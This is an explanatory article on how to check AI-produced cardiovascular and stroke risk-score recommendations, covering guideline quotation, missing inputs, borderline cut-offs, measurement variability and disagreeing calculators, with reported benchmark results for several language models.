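On US hospital records covering three diseases, GLEAN's discrimination was above 0.94 on a scale read like the C-statistic. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, was below 0.10, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Using GLEAN to choose among several attempts at each diagnosis raised accuracy from 55.6% to 77.5%. The guidelines mattered, because ratings from a judge without them didn't reliably separate correct from incorrect work.

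Adding up evidence suits diagnosis. In one of the paper's examples, a patient's examination doesn't fit acute diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, but blood tests and a scan later support the diagnosis. But a single false claim is enough to undermine a recommendation based on a risk score. Suppose the judge rates five of the six claims at 0.95 and the claim that the patient is in scope at 0.05. The low rating cancels one of the high ones, leaving a total of 11.8, the same as if there were only four claims, all rated 0.95.

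GLEAN's full version also gives less weight to earlier steps, including the scope check, which usually comes first. Zhang and colleagues did not test GLEAN on treatment decisions. A verifier for those decisions should probably report the lowest-rated step instead of a combined score.

### Quoting the guideline word for word

A reader can check a claim faster if the AI quotes the passage that supports it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on 222 invented clinical questions, giving them relevant sections of four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models had to follow each clinical claim with an exact quotation. A program checked that the quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. A language model then judged whether the quotation supported every part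 of the claim. On a sample of 70 claims, this judge agreed with two human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other.

The table shows results for four of the models. The last column also counts claims that the judge could fully support after searching the same guideline sections for better quotations.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Fully supported after a further search |
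|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

A low figure in the third column often means that the quotation was too short, not that the claim was false. For example, one model wrote that high-intensity statins are preferred for people at high risk, and gave the drugs' doses and the expected fall in LDL cholesterol. Its quotation supported the preference but didn't include the doses or the size of the fall.

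Other mismatches affect treatment more directly. Across all 14 models, about 7,000 claims had a genuine quotation. The main fault in 293 of them was overstating the strength of the recommendation, for example by changing "may be reasonable" to "should". Another 115 applied the recommendation to a wider group of people than the quotation did. Only two contradicted their quotations.

The judge had the question, the claim and the quotation, but no patient record. If an AI accurately quoted the task force's recommendation for the patient with an LDL of 195, this check could pass the claim even though the recommendation excludes her. Someone would still have to read the exclusions and compare them with her results.

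The table shows how recalculation, step rating and quotation apply to each of the six claims in a recommendation. It is based on how each method works, because none of these studies tested the claims separately.

| Claim | Recalculation | Step rating | Word-for-word quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is in scope | Only for limits built into the program | Yes, but a high total can hide a failure | Shows the limits if quoted, but not whether the patient meets them |
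| The inputs are right | No | May reveal that a test is missing | Yes, if the AI also quotes the patient's record |
| The formula and version are right | Only if the verifier chooses the formula independently | Yes, if the guideline names them | Yes, if the guideline names them |
| The arithmetic is right | Yes | Not reliably | No |
| The score reaches the cut-off | Yes | Not reliably | Shows the cut-off but doesn't compare the score with it |
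| The guideline ties the action to the cut-off | No | Yes, in the judge's opinion | Yes, including how strongly |

### Correct quotations from superseded guidelines

A quotation can be exact and fully support a claim, but come from a guideline that no longer applies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and it could arise with their own test material, which includes a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease alongside the 2026 cholesterol guideline. The 2019 document dates from when the 2018 cholesterol guideline was in force, so a model could quote its statin advice exactly and still be out of date, and the check would count the claim as fully supported.

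Kaul and Khurshid describe a similar weakness in an answer that OpenEvidence gave about a real patient at the Mayo Clinic. The answer followed "older 2018 guidelines" that relied on a widely available substitute for more precise laboratory measurements. It ignored the patient's precise results and didn't mention that newer sources might treat them differently. They criticise this use of evidence but don't claim that the final treatment plan was wrong.

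The 45-year-old man from the PREVENT example shows how an outdated answer can pass every check. Suppose an AI follows the 2018 cholesterol guideline. It calculates his ten-year risk as 2.7% with the PCE, correctly quotes the guideline's definition of low risk as below 5%, and advises diet and exercise without a statin. The inputs and arithmetic are right, and the 2018 guideline calls for that equation. But under the 2026 guideline, his thirty-year risk makes a statin reasonable.

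Advice based on an outdated source can still be correct. For the same man at age 60, each guideline recommends a statin when used with its own equation. A verifier should therefore report that the source is out of date and then work out whether the current guideline gives different advice.

A quotation doesn't show whether a later guideline has replaced its source. The verifier needs a maintained list of guidelines that records when each one appeared, when its publisher last amended it and what has replaced it. The year in the title isn't enough, because publishers can amend guidelines without renaming them, as NICE did with its 2023 guideline.

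An adequate verdict for the 45-year-old man would be: "The calculation and quotation are correct, but the 2026 guideline has replaced the 2018 one. Under the newer guideline, a moderate-intensity statin is reasonable (class 2a) because his thirty-year risk is above 10%."

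## Missing data, borderline results and scores that disagree

Recomputing a score gives a clear yes or no when the record holds every input, the result is well away from the cut-off and only one guideline applies. Many of the patients described so far don't meet all three conditions. After the QRISK2 fault, people already on a statin had no usable untreated score. The man of 60 was only a tenth of a percentage point above a cut-off, and the woman's score of 2 led to different advice under different guidelines. A verifier can still give a useful verdict on such patients, but needs more options than "right" and "wrong".

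### Missing inputs

If an input is missing, a verifier can calculate the score twice, once with the value that makes it as low as possible and once with the value that makes it as high as possible. Call the results S_min and S_max, and the cut-off T. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, define a case as determinable if

S_min ≥ T or S_max < T,

because the missing value then can't change the answer. If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the verdict is "undetermined", and the verifier should name the missing item.

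Suppose an AI writes that an anticoagulant "is recommended" under the European guideline. The patient's scan report mentions coronary artery calcium but not whether the disease is significant, so it is unknown whether the patient gets the vascular disease point on CHA2DS2-VA.

| Total without vascular disease | Possible totals | European advice | Verdict on "is recommended" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | None, or consider treatment | Contradicted |
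| 1 | 1 or 2 | Consider treatment, or recommended | Undetermined: vascular disease |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | Recommended | Supported |

The woman of 60 with treated hypertension is in the second row, and if she also had diabetes she would be in the third. The verdict depends on the AI's wording as well as the score. If the AI had written that an anticoagulant "should at least be considered", the record would support the advice in the second row too.

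The same method works for a risk equation. Suppose the HDL result is missing for the 60-year-old man whose PREVENT risk was 5.1%. His estimated risk falls steadily as HDL rises, so two calculations are enough to find its range. The estimate is 6.9% at an HDL of 20 mg/dL and 2.6% at 100 mg/dL, so the statin recommendation depends on the missing result. It is more helpful to work backwards to the HDL values at which the recommendation changes. The guideline recommends a statin if his HDL is 46 mg/dL or lower, and considers one reasonable if it is between 47 and 88 mg/dL.

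If he smoked and the missing value were his creatinine, the guideline would recommend a statin whatever the result. Any eGFR from 60 to 120 gives a risk between 6.8% and 7.3%, and a lower eGFR gives a higher risk.

A missing optional input matters less, because PREVENT has versions that don't use it. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* used the full version when at least two of the three optional values were available, and otherwise used a version with fewer inputs.

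Some calculators replace missing values with averages. When a cholesterol ratio, blood pressure or body mass index is missing, QRISK uses the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, as Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) explain in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*. Fewer than two in five patients in the English records they studied had a cholesterol ratio on file. According to *Missing data and prediction*, an average is only suitable for the average person. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* favours estimating the missing value from the rest of the patient's record. Both methods give a best guess, and the doctor can check whether the advice depends on it by comparing the lowest and highest scores the missing value could plausibly produce.

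#### Whether language models notice the gap

Watanabe and colleagues tested eight language models on incomplete cases built from 16 clinical scores, using only the scores that each model could explain correctly. With complete data, the models answered 93% to 100% of cases correctly. When the missing items could have changed the answer, the models identified this in 11% (GPT-5.2) to 64% (Llama 4 Maverick) of cases. In about four fifths of the errors that a physician analysed, the model had filled in a plausible value for the missing item.

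Prompting Llama 4 Maverick to admit uncertainty helped it recognise undeterminable cases (it identified 86% of them), but reduced its accuracy on cases with enough information from 81% to 62%.

More reasoning helps a great deal. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) showed models pairs of incomplete cases and asked which case in each pair contained enough information. GPT-5.5 chose wrongly on 34% of 120 pairs without reasoning, but on only two with the most reasoning.

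Some models still tended to judge by the number of facts, which is a poor guide. On CHADS2, the older stroke score, an 80-year-old with heart failure reaches the cut-off of 2 on those two facts alone. Three facts are known about a patient who has hypertension but neither heart failure nor diabetes, yet that patient could score anything from 1 to 4 if age and stroke history are missing. When the researchers added one more relevant fact to the case that still lacked the decisive one, the number of pairs Claude Opus 4.5 got wrong rose from 15 to 28, even with reasoning.

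Ordinary code can calculate the possible scores without error if the inputs are right. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, had a language model label each input as present, absent or unknown, then used code for the calculation. The test used 1,200 invented emergency cases, six calculators and a simulated clinician who answered questions. The table compares three ways of handling missing inputs.

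| Method | Correct category | Questions per case | Category too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every missing input | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Ask only if the answer could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| Treat missing findings as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |

The last method is the convention in MedCalc-Bench. Half the cases were designed to be undetermined, so the 8.5% rate should not be expected in a clinic, but the direction of the error is a concern. Vera Zúñiga also applied the code to 584 published case reports. Only 52% contained enough information to settle the risk category. The share ranged from 13% for the HEART score to 90% for PERC, a rule for excluding clots in the lungs. In 5% to 7% of the reports, the correct answer lay outside the calculated range because the model had misread an input, and calculating a range only protects against missing values.

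Checking the range of possible scores can also resolve a disagreement without a new test. It is unclear whether the 47-year-old man's statin prescription indicates high cholesterol, so his HEART score could be 4 or 5. Vera Zúñiga classes scores of 4 to 6 as moderate risk, so he is at moderate risk either way.

### Tolerances near a cut-off

MedCalc-Bench's 5% relative tolerance would allow an answer of 4.9% for the man whose PREVENT risk is 5.1%, which would wrongly put him below the 5% statin cut-off. The same can happen with any correct result between 4.76% and 5.26%, or between 9.5% and 10.5% at the 10% cut-off.

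A one-point tolerance, like the one in the Stanford audit, is a bigger problem for a points score. If the correct CHA2DS2-VA score is 1, answers of 0 and 2 also pass, so the European advice could range from no anticoagulant to a recommendation to take one.

A verifier should therefore check that both results fall on the same side of every cut-off before checking whether they are close. Rounding can also move a result across a cut-off. If the 60-year-old man had a systolic pressure of 132 instead of 134, his risk would be 4.97%. A calculator that shows one decimal place would display 5.0%, and an AI that read the display would give him the stronger recommendation.

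### Ordinary variation in blood pressure and cholesterol

A 2 mmHg difference in blood pressure is trivial because a person's readings typically vary by more than that between visits. McAlister, Lethebe and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 221,803 Canadian adults in *Visit-to-visit blood pressure variability is common in primary care patients*. The standard deviation of a person's systolic pressure between visits averaged 8.2 mmHg in people without hypertension and 11.3 mmHg in people with it.

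Blood test results vary less. *Effect of water intake on routine laboratory test parameters in healthy adults* (Zhai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the European laboratory federation's current figures for normal variation within one person as 5.3% for total cholesterol, 5.7% for HDL and 4.4% for creatinine. These figures may be too low over longer periods. *Long-term intra- and inter-individual biological variation of serum lipid* found that total cholesterol varied by about 10% within a year in men taking no cholesterol-lowering drugs.

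*Impact of clinical input variable uncertainties on ten-year atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk* (Gupta, Schiros and colleagues, 2016) calculated the highest and lowest PCE risk for 1,805 Americans by changing the two cholesterol values and systolic pressure by up to 10%, and age by up to a year. For 24% of them, the range included the 7.5% cut-off. One man with a risk of 5.8% had a range from below 5% to above 7.5%. Reaching either end of the range requires every measurement error to push the risk in the same direction, so far fewer than 24% would cross the cut-off on a given day.

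A rough calculation for the man of 60 shows how often that might happen. In the PREVENT equation, a standard deviation of 8.2 mmHg in blood pressure changes the weighted sum *x* by 0.114. The European figures add 0.043 for total cholesterol and 0.033 for HDL, and creatinine hardly matters. If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is

√(0.114² + 0.043² + 0.033²) = 0.126.

If his usual risk is 5.1%, about two thirds of his visits would give a result between 4.5% and 5.8%. The next table shows the chance that the result from a single visit falls on the wrong side of the 5% cut-off for someone like him.

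| Usual PREVENT risk | Chance of a result on the wrong side of 5% |
|---|---|
| 4.0% | 3% |
| 4.5% | 19% |
| 4.9% | 43% |
| 5.1% | 43% |
| 5.5% | 21% |
| 6.0% | 6% |
| 7.0% | Below 1% |

If total cholesterol varied by 10%, the chance at a usual risk of 6.0% would be 9% instead of 6%.

The number of people this affects depends on how many have a risk near the cut-off. Among the MESA participants studied by Murphy and colleagues, 17.9% had a PREVENT risk of 3% to 5% and 28.6% had a risk of 5% to 10%. With that distribution and the same variation, relying on a single visit would put about 4% of people on the wrong side of the 5% cut-off.

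Blood pressure accounts for about four fifths of the variance in this example, so repeating it helps more than repeating the blood test. Averaging all the measurements over two visits would lower the chance of a wrong result from 6% to under 2% for someone whose usual risk is 6.0%. For a man whose usual risk is 5.1%, the chance would fall only from 43% to 41%. No practical number of readings will settle whether he is above or below the cut-off, and he and his doctor may learn more from a calcium scan.

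Points scores have the same problem when a point depends on a measurement. On CHA2DS2-VA, for example, the hypertension point depends on blood pressure readings if the patient is untreated. *Within‐Visit Blood Pressure Variability and Protocol‐Dependent Hypertension Screening Classification* used a Bangladeshi survey that measured people's blood pressure three times in one visit. Of those whose first reading was less than 5 mmHg above the 140/90 limit, 46% were below the limit when their next two readings were averaged. First readings that happen to be high tend to be followed by lower ones, so this isn't a misdiagnosis rate, but it is a good reason to ask which readings the point was based on.

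### Calculators that disagree

Different calculators can classify the same people's risk very differently. *PREVENT Equation* compared nine calculators in Lithuanian women at high risk, and all nine gave the same risk category for only 1.98% of the women. *Comparing six cardiovascular risk prediction models in Haiti* applied each model's own cut-off, and the share of people classed as high risk ranged from 1.8% to 41.4% across the models.

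Scores differ partly because calculators predict different events. In *Cardiovascular disease risk stratification in the Pakistani population*, the average ten-year risk for one group of patients was 9.7% with the PCE and 17.0% with QRISK3. QRISK3 counts transient ischaemic attacks as well as heart attacks and strokes, so its figure should be higher, though probably not by that much.

Disagreement between scores also depends on the cut-offs. *PREVENT vs PCE thresholds for coronary artery calcium referral* applied the older US cut-offs to both equations in a Brazilian cohort. The equations put 70.0% of people in the same category, and PREVENT put nearly all the others in a lower one. In MESA, Murphy and colleagues used each equation with its own cut-offs. The two rules still agreed for only 70.6% of people, but the rest were split more evenly, with 16.4% moving down and 13.1% moving up. Using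 each equation's own cut-offs removed most of the shift towards lower categories, but individual patients still got different answers.

Even equations built from the same data by the same researchers can give the same person different risks. Pate and colleagues developed a series of models from English records, starting with the QRISK2 inputs and adding information such as region and the fall in cardiovascular disease over time. The models ranked people about equally well. But among women whose estimated risk was 9% to 10% in the first model, the middle 95% had estimates from 4.4% to 16.3% in the last. Better data would narrow that range, but a verifier with one woman's record can't tell which model is right about her.

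### Choosing which guideline to apply

When scores disagree, a verifier could apply the guideline in force where the patient lives, look for agreement among several scores, or give a separate verdict for each guideline.

Looking for agreement among scores works badly, even though it seems cautious. If all nine calculators had to agree, the verifier would have no verdict for 98% of the Lithuanian women. A majority vote would give more verdicts, but the result would depend on which calculators someone had chosen to include, and no guideline discussed here recommends a treatment based on a majority of scores.

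When scores disagree, it is better to apply the guideline in force where the patient lives, because it specifies the score, the cut-off and the action together. For example, a the guideline would call for PREVENT with a 5% cut-off for a man in Ohio, and QRISK3 with a 10% cut-off for a man in Leeds. Either result should include a warning if the equation seems miscalibrated.

This rule doesn't work where two guidelines compete. *Comparison of Cardiovascular Risk Estimation and Statin Prescribing in Primary Care* notes that Canada has two cholesterol guidelines, one from its cardiology society and one from a primary care group in Alberta. A separate verdict under each guideline is appropriate there, and also when the record doesn't show where the patient lives. Doing this for every patient would produce long lists of guidelines irrelevant to their care.

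### Five verdicts

A verifier should first check whether the score applies to the patient. For example, the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Updated Guidelines on the Management of Dyslipidemia* advises against using PREVENT in people with end-stage kidney disease or a coronary calcium score of 300 or more. The verifier should mark a PREVENT score for such a patient "out of scope", even if it was calculated correctly.

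For patients in scope, the verifier calculates the lowest and highest possible scores and compares the resulting advice with what the AI wrote. The table applies five verdicts to one example from each earlier case.

| Case | Statement to check | Verdict | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statin rule | Man of 60, PREVENT risk 5.1%: a statin is recommended | Supported | The result is borderline, so repeat his blood pressure |
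| Miscalibrated equations | Man with a PREVENT risk of 4.6%: a statin is recommended | Contradicted | The guideline calls a statin reasonable; his untreated risk may be above 5% |
| Stroke scores | Woman of 60 with hypertension, CHA2DS2-VASc score 2: an anticoagulant is recommended | Supported under the NICE guideline only | The US and European guidelines make a weaker recommendation |
| HAS-BLED | Man of 84, score 4: he should not take an anticoagulant | Contradicted | The score is correct but is not a reason to withhold treatment |
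| QRISK2 fault | Woman on a statin, current score 8%: she never needed it | Undetermined | Her untreated score is missing |
| Scores from patient notes | Man of 47, HEART score 5: moderate risk | Supported | The total may be 4, which is also moderate |
| Audits of MedCalc-Bench | Woman with a glucose of 33 mg/dL: sodium corrected for high glucose is 139.4 | Out of scope | The correction applies only when glucose is high |
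| Whole recommendations | Man of 45, PCE risk 2.7%: no statin | Supported under the 2018 guideline only | The 2026 guideline has replaced it and considers a statin reasonable |

In the stroke example, "only" refers to the three guidelines named in that row. The verifier should also say whether the named guideline is current, as NICE's is, or superseded, as in the last row.

### Returning the work to the clinician

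A busy doctor could object that a verifier like this does only the easy part. If about half of real case reports don't contain enough information to determine the risk category, she will get questions back on those cases, as well as warnings about borderline results. She may find it quicker to calculate the score herself.

However, a definite verdict saves no time if it is wrong and nobody notices. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared language models with physicians as markers of clinical answers. The two models whose marking was closest to the physicians' never abstained, so nothing alerted a physician to check when they were wrong. The study recommends that models defer when they are likely to be wrong, and warns against simply having them abstain more often.

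How much work the doctor has left also depends on how the verifier words the verdict. If it says only "undetermined", the doctor has to review the whole record. The doctor has just one question to answer if it says "Is her coronary disease significant? If so, an anticoagulant is recommended; if not, consider one." In Vera Zúñiga's test, nearly half the questions in the ask-everything method could not have changed the category, and the selective method omitted all of them.

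That saving may be smaller in practice. When the simulated clinician sometimes had no answer or gave a wrong one, the selective method's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 87.0%, mostly because the decisive question remained unresolved. Vera Zúñiga recommends assuming the higher risk category when nobody can supply the information. This makes sense in an emergency department, where the usual result is extra tests or observation. It is less suitable for anticoagulants, because the higher category can mean taking a drug that causes bleeding. In that case, the verdict should stay undetermined, and the doctor and patient should decide knowing what information is missing.

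Borderline warnings also need a limit, because warning everyone whose result could cross a cut-off under Gupta and colleagues' extreme assumptions would affect about a quarter of patients. If the verifier warned only people with a PREVENT risk between 4.5% and 5.5%, around the 5% cut-off, it would flag about 8% of a population like MESA's. Outside that band, the chance that a single visit puts someone on the wrong side of the cut-off is about one in five or less, and it falls quickly as the risk moves further from 5%.
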